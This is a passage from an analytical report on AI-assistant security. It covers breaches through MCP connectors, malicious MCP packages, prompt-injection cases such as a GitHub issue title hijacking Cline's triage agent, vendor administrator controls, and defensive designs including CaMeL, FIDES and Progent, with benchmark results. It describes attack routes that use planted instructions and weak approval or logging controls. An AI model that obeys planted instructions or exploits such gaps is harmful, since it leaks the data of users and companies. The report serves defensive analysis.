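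Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* quotes Context.ai as saying that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai has an interest in stressing the customer's part, but the permissions did matter. A token limited to the files the employee had chosen for a presentation would have given the intruder much less access. A rule like Microsoft's newer default, which sends such requests to an administrator, might have stopped the connection.

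### Airbyte and Chainstack

Airbyte does ordinary data integration, such as copying a company's sales records into its reporting database every night. This work doesn't need a language model, but Airbyte must store credentials for both ends of each connection. Stored credentials also attract thieves to AI connectors, which makes Airbyte a useful comparison.

On 16 November 2026 an attacker broke into Airbyte Cloud, the version of its software that Airbyte hosts. Tricot (2026), in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, blames two weaknesses. One of Airbyte's MCP servers had insufficient security controls, and a tool for building new connectors could reach the company's internal network. Because of the MCP server's role, this was partly an AI-connector breach too.

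The attacker began probing at 2:18 a.m. and by 11:00 a.m. had secrets from the system that builds Airbyte's software. The attacker reached the first customer credentials at 6:20 p.m. Airbyte declared an incident about four hours later and had shut down the whole service by 4:45 the next morning.

Airbyte either confirmed or could not rule out that the attacker had read the credentials of about 20% of its Cloud customers. It found no evidence that the attacker took the data Airbyte was copying, but that finding covers only Airbyte's side. An attacker could also use a stolen database password to log in directly to a customer's database, and only the customer's logs would show it. Airbyte told affected customers to search those logs.

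On 25 November, the attacker used what remained of this access to publish tampered versions of Airbyte's software and nine of its connectors on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-to-run programs. For a few hours, the tampered versions could send credentials to an outside server. Airbyte has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived, narrower ones, and its MCP server was still offline in early December.

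An MCP server was also involved in a breach at Chainstack, which runs servers for blockchain applications. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* reports that the attacker got in on 26 October through a test installation of a monitoring program that still had its default password. From there, the attacker reached an internal MCP server that required no login and had administrator rights over the development systems. Using credentials gathered along the way, the attacker then got into parts of the live systems and queried a database of customers' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. Chainstack blocked the intruder on 31 October.

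The MCP server was only one step in the Chainstack breach, which began with a default password. But requiring a login or making the server read-only would have limited what the intruder could do at that step.

Both companies think the attacker used Artex, an open-source program in which language models coordinate an intrusion. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents in the United States involving programs of this kind. The agency says these programs exploit the same weaknesses as before but let attackers work faster and hit more organisations. A forgotten MCP server with no login may once have gone unnoticed for months, but that is less likely when software can search for such servers around the clock.

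### Connectors built to steal

Sometimes the connector itself is malicious. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package for sending email from an assistant, secretly blind-copied an outsider on every message the assistant wrote. Users had given the package full permission to send mail, and BeyondMachines notes that their assistants could not detect the extra recipient.

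Koi's estimate of about 300 affected organisations extrapolates from download counts, so the true number could be well above or below that.

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes another real attack, which the security company Apiiro uncovered. Two MCP servers on GitHub posed as tools for cryptocurrency traders. When an assistant started one of them on a Windows computer, the server installed a program that steals information and another that replaces any cryptocurrency address the user copies with one of the attackers' own. The attackers' addresses received about $49,900, but that figure is not a measure of victims' losses, and Apiiro did not say how many victims there were.

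In Apiiro's test, the malware ran before the assistant had called any tools. Reviewing every tool call would not have protected a user who had already decided to install the server. The attackers had also tried to make installing it look safe. Most of the accounts that had endorsed or commented on the projects appeared to be fake, and one of the projects came first in 18 of 54 searches that a programmer might run.

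These servers targeted individual traders, but one installed on a work laptop would run with the employee's permissions. Directories of MCP servers offer little protection. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed servers. Some listings pointed to expired domains, which someone else could buy, just as Noma bought one in the ForcedLeak demonstration.

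### Flaws in shared code and servers with no login

Many MCP servers and clients rely on the same few libraries, so a mistake in one can affect many products. Three recent flaws could have exposed tokens or private replies.

| Software | What could go wrong | Fixed in | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP library for Python | A malicious server obtains an application's login credentials | 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 | A researchers' test |
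| Official MCP library for TypeScript | One client receives another's replies | 2.3.0, with changes to the server's own code | The maintainers' advisory |
| MCP server for Terraform, a tool that manages cloud systems | The server uses one user's token for later users | 1.1.0 | An official notice |

An application built with the official MCP Python SDK gets its sign-in address from the MCP server, and older versions of the SDK did not always check that address. A malicious server could make the application send its credentials to the attacker. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that the security company Cycode used credentials stolen this way to get a working access token.

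The fixed versions came out in September 2026, but the update has no effect on two of the library's sign-in methods until the developer also names the expected login service. Those methods are for programs that sign in with nobody present. One version gives a warning about this extra step, but Python hides that type of warning by default.

KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes the same difficulty with TypeScript, where fixing three of five flaws required each developer to change their own code. The project published the flaws on 20 October, the day before the attacker first tested Mittwald's server, but the timing does not show that the two events are connected. The Terraform flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16498* (2026) rates 10, the maximum severity, also came from a server that failed to keep its users apart.

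Other servers don't require a login. *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that 53% of 8,774 remote MCP servers have no authentication. This figure overstates the danger, because a server that only looks up public documentation doesn't need a login. The number of open servers that hold private data or can change anything would be a better measure of the risk, but the figure doesn't show that.

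The evidence on gateways, which route a company's requests to several models, is more worrying because gateways store valuable keys. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) found that nearly one in ten of about 3,000 public installations of the LiteLLM gateway accepted a default master key or required no login. A separate flaw let people open MCP sessions with invalid tokens, and the security company Wiz confirmed it was exploitable on hundreds of installations. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) describe real intrusions into LiteLLM gateways in which attackers collected credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

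### Have real attackers used planted instructions?

Attackers have also tried to manipulate models. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists prompt injection among the attacks recorded on decoy servers run by the security company Wiz. Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy Flowise server where an intruder stole credentials and tried to misuse the AI agent. Decoys hold nothing of value and have no employees asking them questions, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a planted email succeeds against a working assistant.

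Planted instructions probably played a part in at least one real breach. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI programming assistant, that installed another AI agent on users' computers. About a week earlier, the researcher Adnan Khan had described how text in the title of a GitHub issue could manipulate the agent that sorted Cline's issues and lead to the theft of Cline's publishing credentials. Khan says someone else found his demonstration and used it against Cline. As in GitLost, the agent read text from strangers and started work without waiting for an employee.

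Large scans have found many planted instructions but less evidence of theft. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported finding more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in links from two months of email traffic. The prompts mostly asked assistants to remember a company as a trusted source, which is closer to underhand marketing than to theft. Google researchers who searched a public archive of webpages found many pranks and attempts to influence search results, along with a few attempts at theft, most of them crude.

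A scan can show that someone planted an instruction, but not whether an assistant followed it. It is also most likely to find widespread instructions. For example, a supplier who wanted one firm's contract prices would email one manager, and that email would never appear in an archive of public webpages.

Nobody has publicly identified a victim of EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak, but victims may have gone unnoticed. Mittwald's attacker opened accounts and broke into 56 projects but went undetected for eight days. In the supplier-email example, the log might show nothing unusual. An investigator would need the text the model had read to recognise the theft, and many companies don't keep it.

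If the data leaves from the provider's servers, the provider may be the only one with a record of the request, and the provider can fix a hosted service without telling customers what changed. A company that later learns a competitor has its prices may have no reason to suspect the assistant.

Attackers may also have had easier options, which could partly explain the lack of known victims. A stolen token works every time until someone revokes it, whichever model the customer uses, while a planted instruction has to get past a model that may resist almost every attempt.

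The absence of published cases is much better evidence against a large campaign than against a few targeted thefts. Suppose planted instructions led to 20 successful thefts in a year, and each had a 2% chance that someone would notice it, identify the cause and publish the case. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 500 thefts, it would be less than one in 20,000. This calculation assumes that each theft's chance of discovery is independent of the others. If all 500 passed through one provider that kept poor logs, they could all stay hidden.

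## What can administrators restrict, and do the restrictions hold?

Administrators can turn connectors off, prevent some from being used together, hide files from an assistant and require a person to approve certain actions, but they can't make a model harder to deceive. Microsoft's controls for Copilot Studio cover both individual connectors and combinations of them.

### Connector groups in Copilot Studio

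By default, any employee who builds an agent in Copilot Studio can use any connector, according to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*. An administrator can narrow that choice with a data policy, which classifies each connector as business, non-business or blocked. No agent can use a blocked connector, and one agent cannot combine business and non-business connectors, because the two groups cannot share data.

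Suppose the purchasing manager builds an agent that reads supplier contracts in SharePoint and converts their prices with exchange rates from a bank's website. The agent needs a SharePoint connector and the HTTP connector, which sends web requests. The administrator could set the policy in three ways.

| Policy | Can the manager publish the agent? | Where can its web requests go? |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint and HTTP in separate groups | No | Nowhere |
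| Both in one group | Yes | Any address |
| Both in one group, with a list of allowed addresses | Yes | The bank's address |

If the two tools are in separate groups, Copilot Studio reports a violation and disables the Publish button. The manager could still build one agent for contracts and another for exchange rates, then copy the figures between them by hand. That is slower, but the contracts can't leave through the web tool.

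The agent works when both connectors are in one group. But if the manager lets the model fill in any part of the web address, the agent meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. A supplier could then plant an instruction in a contract and receive the firm's other prices in a web request.

The list of allowed addresses suits this agent, since an exchange-rate page is unlikely to forward requests or collect data for an attacker.

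Microsoft argues that data policies are more dependable than reviewing each finished agent. A reviewer has to spot every capability the company didn't approve, while a policy prevents employees from using a blocked connector at all. Microsoft has enforced the policies for all customers since early 2025, including for agents it had previously exempted.

The groups do not distinguish between connectors that read data and connectors that send it out. A company would probably put SharePoint and Outlook together in the business group, since its staff use both for work. An agent with both could read a contract and email it to an outsider without violating the policy.

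Administrators can separately block event triggers, which let an incoming email start an agent with nobody present, and can stop employees from publishing agents that anyone with a link can use. Blocking a connector also blocks any MCP tools that depend on it.

### Labels, rules and search limits

Data policies cover the agents that employees build. To restrict Microsoft 365 Copilot itself, administrators mostly control which data it may use.

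Microsoft lets companies use sensitivity labels only as markings or add protection such as encryption. A data-loss rule can then act on a label, typically by excluding everything labelled "Confidential" from Copilot's processing.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a small test of such a rule. The author sent a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The rule protected the email's content, but the reply confirmed that the project existed.

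Microsoft has since widened the protection. Its *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that, from mid-April, these rules would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever an employee stores them, including on a laptop. Its *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026) describes the expansion of a separate label setting to block all of Microsoft's connected services that analyse the contents of those files.

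None of this protects an unlabelled file. The draft redundancy list that someone saved on an open site would probably have had no label, because whoever saved it hadn't thought about who could read it.

An administrator can instead hide a whole SharePoint site with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery. In Microsoft's own tests, Copilot could still find a file on a hidden site if the user had recently worked with it, and could use a file that the user had open in an Office application. These results contradict VentureBeat, which recommends the setting because data from a hidden site supposedly never enters the model's context. The setting makes accidental discovery less likely, but a manipulated assistant could still reach the files an employee uses most.

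### Microsoft's test of four assistants

In its SharePoint test of 18 May 2026, Microsoft gave Copilot and three rivals (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) a file's name and a link, and asked each to summarise the file. It repeated the request with different protections on the file. ChatGPT used GPT-5.5 Thinking, Claude used Opus 4.7, and Copilot and Gemini were on their automatic settings. Microsoft does not report how many times it ran each test.

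| Protection on the file | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, with a rule blocking Copilot | Blocked | Read it | Read it | Read it |
| Encrypting label | Read it | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it |
| Encrypting label, with a rule blocking Copilot | Blocked | Could not decrypt it | Could not decrypt it | Decrypted a "content preview" |
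| Encrypting label that forbids extracting content, file open in Excel | Blocked | Summarised it | Not applicable | Summarised it |
| Site open only to groups that exclude the user | No access | No access | No access | Gave a brief summary from search metadata |

The data-loss rule in the first row was a setting for Copilot, and Microsoft does not say that SharePoint passes such rules on to other companies' software. Microsoft presents the result as its rivals' failure to honour the rule, but it is weak evidence that they disregarded a restriction they could have detected. The result is still a useful warning that a company's existing rules may not cover a newly connected assistant.

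Encryption was more effective. None of the three rivals' connectors could fully open an encrypted file, even for a user with permission to read it. *ChatGPT Enterprise Apps Grab Some Work IQ* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) independently reports the same limit for ChatGPT. This also gives Microsoft a commercial advantage, because an employee who wants help with an encrypted contract has to use Copilot.

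Once the file was open in Excel, however, add-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic summarised it even though its label forbade extracting the content, presumably because Excel had already decrypted it for the user. A company that blocks a connector should therefore check whether employees have installed an Office add-in for the same assistant.

Claude could not decrypt a file that had only an encrypting label, but it decrypted a preview when the file also had a rule against Copilot. This is hard to explain, because that rule should not help Claude open anything. The two files or requests may have differed in some other way, or Claude's behaviour may vary between attempts.

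Microsoft compared its own product with its rivals' and chose conditions that mostly involved Microsoft's own protections. It also left out email, where Copilot had failed to apply a data-loss rule three months earlier.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Takes Aim at ChatGPT* (2026) similarly criticized an earlier Microsoft comparison of Copilot and ChatGPT. It agreed that ChatGPT could not open encrypted files, but noted that Copilot depends on data-loss rules that a bug can undermine.

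Part of the May table may now be out of date. According to Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available*, customers can choose Microsoft sensitivity labels that mark files and emails Claude should not read, through its Microsoft 365 connector or in its Office add-ins. Anthropic offers this only "on a best-effort basis", and only an organisation's Owners, its most senior administrators, can choose the labels. A company that already has rules for Copilot has to set up separate rules for Claude and keep the two sets consistent.

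### When Copilot read confidential emails

In early 2026, a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in customers' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though the labels and the customers' data-loss prevention rules were meant to stop it. No attacker was involved.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft logged it on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours. On 19 February, Microsoft was still monitoring the fix as it reached the remaining customers. VentureBeat reports that Britain's National Health Service was among the organisations affected, but Microsoft has not disclosed how many there were.

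Microsoft told The Stack that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, since the users had written the emails themselves. Microsoft also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", which is true of the access controls but misleading about the policies. Customers had written policies to keep these emails away from Copilot, and the policies failed to do so for about four weeks.

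The failure also removed a protection against attackers. When Copilot can't process an email, an attacker who deceives Copilot can't use it to get at that email, even if the user is allowed to open it. Nobody has reported an attack that exploited the fault.

VentureBeat says that no customer's security software raised an alarm, because everything happened on Microsoft's servers. The reports from January suggest that some customers noticed Copilot using emails it should have skipped, although VentureBeat says customers discovered the fault only because Microsoft published an advisory.

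VentureBeat sensibly suggests placing labelled test messages in chosen folders each month and checking that Copilot refuses to reveal them. The Project Bunny email was such a test, although its author ran it after the fix arrived. A company that tested only its inbox would have missed the fault, so the test messages need to cover every folder.

### Controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* separates three decisions: who may use an app, which actions the app can take, and when ChatGPT must ask for approval. For example, an administrator could give the purchasing team a mail app that can search messages but not send them. Some apps don't offer separate controls for each action, so the administrator has to allow the whole app or none of it.

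Administrators can also decide in advance whether to allow all new actions an app gains, only those that read data, or none. This matters because a connector can become more powerful after a company has approved it. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that on 7 July 2026 its Microsoft 365 connector, which could previously only search and read, gained tools for sending email and changing files. Administrators had to consent to the new permissions and turn the tools on.

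OpenAI generally turns new apps off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise but turns apps on by default in ChatGPT Business. Smaller companies are probably more likely to use Business and less likely to have someone whose job is to review the list of apps.

OpenAI warns that content ChatGPT has already copied into a synced index can remain available when an administrator limits an app's direct actions. An administrator who turns off live access to Google Drive therefore has to check the sync settings too.

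Anthropic's controls for Claude Enterprise work tool by tool. A role can allow a tool unconditionally, require approval for each call, or block it. If an employee has several roles, the most permissive one applies, up to a limit the organisation sets for everyone.

For example, the purchasing manager might have a general staff role that blocks sending email and a purchasing role that allows it with approval. The manager can then send email with approval, because a block in one role doesn't override a permission in another. Only an organisation-wide block would prevent this. These role settings apply only to employees whose account type is "Custom", so they don't affect anyone who still has the standard account type.

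In its training material for administrators, Anthropic recommends that most organisations start with read-only connectors and add write access when a team has shown a need for it and the person responsible for the risk has agreed. This is good advice for preventing accidental changes, but it does less to prevent theft.

In advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends planning for the worst an attacker could do with an assistant's tools. Administrators can exclude a tool from that worst case if they block it, but requiring approval isn't enough, because the employee may approve the wrong call.

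Some controls inspect content as well as restricting tools. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) announced that a customer's own server could check every prompt and tool result before Claude reads it, and block anything that breaks the customer's rules. In principle, the server could stop a supplier's email that contained planted instructions, if it recognised them. Forkast reported that at launch the feature did not inspect Claude's answers, voice conversations or image-only content. It also could not remove one passage and let the rest through, so a single suspicious sentence could lead the server to block the whole result.

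Google's Model Armor filter screens traffic in Gemini Enterprise. Mint Security, a consultancy, says that customers configure the filter but Google's systems make each decision, whereas Anthropic's customers can run whatever checks they like. It also says OpenAI had no comparable filter for ChatGPT Enterprise. A customer-run filter is more flexible, but the customer must write good rules and keep the server running.

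### Do people notice a bad request?

Approval prompts are supposed to catch the calls that other controls allow. Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts, which may be a sign of approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most requests are legitimate.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests and one of them would send data to an attacker. A careful user who refused only that one would approve 99.9% of the requests, while a careless user might approve it and refuse 70 harmless ones, approving 93%. To measure whether approval prompts work, researchers would need to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many people refuse the harmful ones.

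Some approval prompts are also much easier to judge than others. In the supplier-email example, a prompt to open a competitor's contract would look like normal purchasing work. The manager is more likely to notice something wrong with a prompt to email prices to an unfamiliar address, if it shows the address and the message. OpenAI's setting that allows reading without approval but asks before changes would skip the first prompt, so the manager could focus on the second.

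Makers are moving towards fewer approval prompts. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes an automatic approval mode that is becoming the default on Team plans. On Enterprise plans, most new tasks still start with manual approval. A separate organisation-wide setting controls whether employees can skip approval when a connector makes changes.

An administrator's approval settings may not cover every agent. OpenAI's settings for apps apply to ChatGPT conversations, while the builder of a workspace agent (a custom assistant that a team shares) decides when that agent asks for approval. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that make changes require approval by default, but builders can alter this.

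Builders can also limit the values that an action accepts. If a mail action could send only to company addresses, the agent could not email prices to a competitor, no matter how many prompts the manager approved. Such limits take more effort to set up than an approval prompt, but they don't rely on anyone noticing a problem.

### What the logs record

Logs can help a company investigate a theft if they are detailed enough. Help Net Security's *Anthropic adds 28 security and compliance integrations for Claude* (2026) describes two kinds of record available to Claude Enterprise customers. One contains chats, uploaded files and projects. The other lists events such as logins, administrators' actions and changes to settings. The second could show that someone had turned on a risky connector, but not what Claude did with it.

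OpenAI's records of app activity can include both the request ChatGPT sent to an app and the app's response. That would help an investigator find the supplier's email and the call that followed it. But coverage varies by app, and OpenAI tells customers to check each app before relying on its logs. OpenAI's compliance platform is available only to eligible Enterprise and education customers, so a company on the Business edition cannot use it.

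Companies can bring some of these records into Purview, Microsoft's system for labels, data-loss rules and auditing. Cloud Wars reported in June 2026 that Microsoft was adding Claude Enterprise to Purview. For conversations with Claude and ChatGPT Enterprise, Microsoft lists auditing as supported, but labels and data-loss prevention as unsupported. An administrator can therefore see these conversations in Purview but can't use it to block them, the gap Microsoft had criticised in its May test.

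The records also arrive late. McDowell's *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT* reports that Claude's data takes about a day to appear. In the ReLeak demonstration against Copilot, data left within eight minutes of the end of a conversation. If Copilot's records were similarly delayed, a security team would learn of such a theft the next day at the earliest. The team could still replace stolen passwords then, but it would be too late to keep a stolen contract secret.

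Logs can be wrong as well as late. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* reports that Copilot drew criticism in September 2025 over a glitch that allowed false audit logs. Administrators can check for this the same way they check a data-loss rule, by asking the assistant to open a harmless test file and seeing whether the log records it.

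## Can a system be built so that a deceived model does little harm?

Some researchers assume that planted instructions will sometimes deceive even a very resistant model, so they use ordinary software to limit what a deceived model can do. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, settles the assistant's plan before any model reads outside text. Microsoft's FIDES, from the same year, labels data and blocks certain data flows. Progent and several later designs grant only the permissions a task needs.

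One ordinary task shows how they differ. The purchasing manager types, "Pay the invoice that our paper supplier emailed this morning." The invoice is for £4,200, and the assistant can search mail, open files, send email and make payments. Suppose the email comes in one of three versions. The honest version contains only the invoice. The hijacking version also contains an instruction, planted by an attacker, to send a competitor's contract prices to an outside address. The fraudulent version contains no instruction, but someone has replaced the supplier's account number with their own.

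### Settling the plan before reading the email

CaMeL divides the work between two models, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. A planning model sees the manager's request but no outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but cannot influence which tools the assistant uses. Paying the invoice takes four steps:

1. The planning model writes a short program that finds the supplier's email, gets the account number and amount from it, and makes the payment.
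2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the account number and amount.
4. The interpreter, which has recorded that both values came from the email, checks the payment against a written rule before making it.

The hijacking email fails because the program has no step that opens a contract or sends a message, and nothing in the email can add one. Even if the email completely deceives the quarantined model, the model can only return a wrong account number or amount.

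But the fraudster only needs to supply a wrong account number. The program pays whatever account is in the email, so only the rule in the last step can stop the fraud. The company could require account numbers to come from its own list of suppliers. Without such a list, the manager would have to confirm every emailed invoice, including legitimate ones.

The same separation stops some legitimate work. Suppose the finance director emails instructions for this month's invoices, and the manager tells the assistant to carry them out. The planning model can't write a program for steps it hasn't read. It could write rules for predictable cases, such as paying only invoices below £5,000, but not for an open-ended list of jobs.

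Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small, using AgentDojo, whose tasks cover office work, Slack, banking and travel. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 when the models had no defence. But when there were no attacks, the models completed 24.9% of the tasks with CaMeL and 59.4% without it. Many of the models struggled to write working programs. On eight of them, more than 15% of runs ended without one, even after repeated repairs.

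Stronger models may lose less of their ability to complete tasks when they use CaMeL. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models grew. The largest Gemma model completed 55.5% of tasks under attack with CaMeL and 63.4% without it. But Xu and colleagues found no such trend across all 15 models, and none of the 15 was among the strongest commercial models.

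Their own design, CapLite, doesn't need a program. A model lists the changes it intends to make before it reads any outside text, and no later component can add to the list. Software then allows a change only if the user's request states every value that determines whom or what the change affects. The manager's request contains neither the account number nor the amount, so CapLite would ask the manager to confirm both. That stops the fraud only if the manager notices the account is wrong.

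No attack on CapLite succeeded in the same 13,935 runs. To find out why, the researchers removed its protections one at a time on eight of the models. When they let the model add changes after reading outside text, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they instead stopped checking values against the request, 106 succeeded, but the models completed 5.6 percentage points more of the harmless tasks.

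### Labelling data by trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which attaches two labels to every piece of data, one recording whether the data is trusted and the other recording who may read it.

When the system combines data, it labels the result with the restrictions of every source. A summary that draws on any untrusted text is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read a contract, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read an email, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

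Software then applies two kinds of rule. An action with real consequences, such as a payment, must result from a decision that no untrusted text influenced. A message may go only to people who are entitled to read everything in it. Some tools must satisfy both rules, and others only one.

If the planning model read every email, all its later decisions would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text, or ask an isolated model to extract something from it. It can also read the text itself, but then it faces tighter restrictions for the rest of the task. A company might let it see a yes-or-no answer from the isolated model without those restrictions, because one bit leaves an attacker very little room for instructions.

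For the genuine invoice, the planning model decides to pay because the manager asked it to. The isolated model extracts the account number and amount into new envelopes, which go to the payment tool unopened, so FIDES can pay without asking anyone. The hijacking email has no effect while it stays sealed. If the planning model opened it and followed the instruction, FIDES would block the resulting message to the outsider, because the decision to send it would be untrusted and the outsider has no right to read the prices.

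The fraudulent invoice would go through under the rules that Costa and colleagues used in their tests, because their payment rule checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but not where the account number came from. FIDES supports a stricter rule that checks both. That rule would stop the fraud, but it would also block every honest invoice whose account number came only from an email.

FIDES also has trouble with the finance director's email. The planning model has to open the email to learn what to do, and after that the model can't make payments. Costa and colleagues found that many banking tasks failed for this reason.

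In the FIDES security test on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected assistant running on GPT-4o. When FIDES hid data but didn't enforce its rules, 21 attacks succeeded, and none did once it enforced them. Both models in the next table are now old, but the comparison shows which losses a better model can recover.

| Tasks completed with no attack | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with FIDES | o1 alone | o1 with FIDES |
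|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

The stronger model, o1, recovered much of the loss in travel and office work, but little of it in banking and Slack. In those two areas, about 43% of the tasks required the planning model to act on what it had read. FIDES with o1 came close to completing the other 57% or so, which is the most its rules allow. A better model would therefore gain little there unless the company loosened the rules or let someone approve exceptions.

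The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real company doesn't know which fields future attacks will use and could easily trust a field that an outsider can edit.

The tests also didn't treat the assistant's answer to its user as a way for data to leave, although EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used that route. FIDES can check answers too, but a company would have to write a rule requiring it.

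### Granting only what the task needs

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call without changing how the assistant plans. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy that lists the permitted calls and the values they may contain. Ordinary software then blocks every other call.

The policy can change as the assistant learns more. After a tool returns a result, a model may propose a new policy, and a solver (a program that can prove logical statements) compares it with the old one. If the new policy permits nothing the old one didn't, the software applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval.

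For the invoice, the first policy might allow only a search for the supplier's email. After reading the email, the model would propose paying £4,200 to the account given there, and Progent would ask the manager to approve the payment. A proposal to email contract prices would also need approval, and the manager would have a good chance of noticing something odd.

But the first policy might allow a payment to any account, since the manager asked for a payment. A proposal to restrict payments to the account in the email would then narrow the policy, so Progent would apply it automatically even if the account belonged to a fraudster. The solver can't check whether an account number is right. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

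Progent can handle the finance director's email if someone approves the extra permissions. If a company set it to refuse all permission expansions automatically, it couldn't complete that task.

In the developers' tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on task completion. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, the developers automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies in AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

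Later tests were less favourable. Xu and colleagues found that attacks got past Progent on 14 of the 15 models they tested, including 132 of 929 attacks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Larger Qwen3 models were easier to deceive, and the policies they wrote didn't make up for it. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that Progent reduced task completion by 64–75% on three of four models without measurably improving security. The quality of a policy depends on the model that writes it, and automated tests usually have nobody to refuse a bad expansion of the policy.

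*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised Progent for relying on a model to ignore malicious text when it updates the policy. The solver addresses part of that criticism because a deceived model can no longer expand permissions silently, but this safeguard fails if approval is automatic.

### Smaller and shorter permissions

MiniScope, another system for limiting permissions, works with the OAuth scopes that connectors already use and calculates the smallest set that covers the assistant's plan. But *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) questions whether there is always a single smallest set. Google's services often accept any one of several scopes for the same operation. If one scope covers all of the manager's mail and another covers attachments in both mail and shared folders, either would let the assistant open the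 invoice. Neither scope contains the other, so someone has to decide which extra access is less dangerous.

A scope also permits a whole kind of operation, such as making payments, regardless of the amount or recipient. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAUTH, which derives permission for specific operations from the user's task. PAUTH allowed every harmless task and blocked every hostile call in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark chosen by PAUTH's developers, and on a separate deployment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may ask for more than the user intended.

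Noyan combines three limits on an assistant's permissions. The employee's department sets the maximum, a classifier predicts which permissions the task needs, and fixed rules forbid dangerous combinations. For a request to summarise an internal wiki page, an engineer's assistant would get only one of the 13 tools it could otherwise use. Noyan's example policy forbids any assistant from reading the database and emailing outsiders in the same task, which would stop it from looking up a customer's order and emailing the customer an answer. Noyan built a set of 600 office requests to train and test the classifier, but has not yet tested the whole design.

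*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes starting an assistant with a small set of permissions and letting it add others that expire automatically, within bounds set by its owner. Each added permission draws on a limited budget. More powerful permissions use more of it, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.

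The assistant can see these prices when it plans, which might make it less careless. Agents often choose a more powerful tool than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time. A deceived model has no reason to stay within the budget, so separate software has to enforce it. This proposal is also untested.

### Meta's Rule of Two

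Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also includes changes such as payments and deletions.

Parkinson and colleagues build the rule into their prices. They multiply the cost by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that a session has already accumulated. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The software doesn't let a session acquire the third property at any price.

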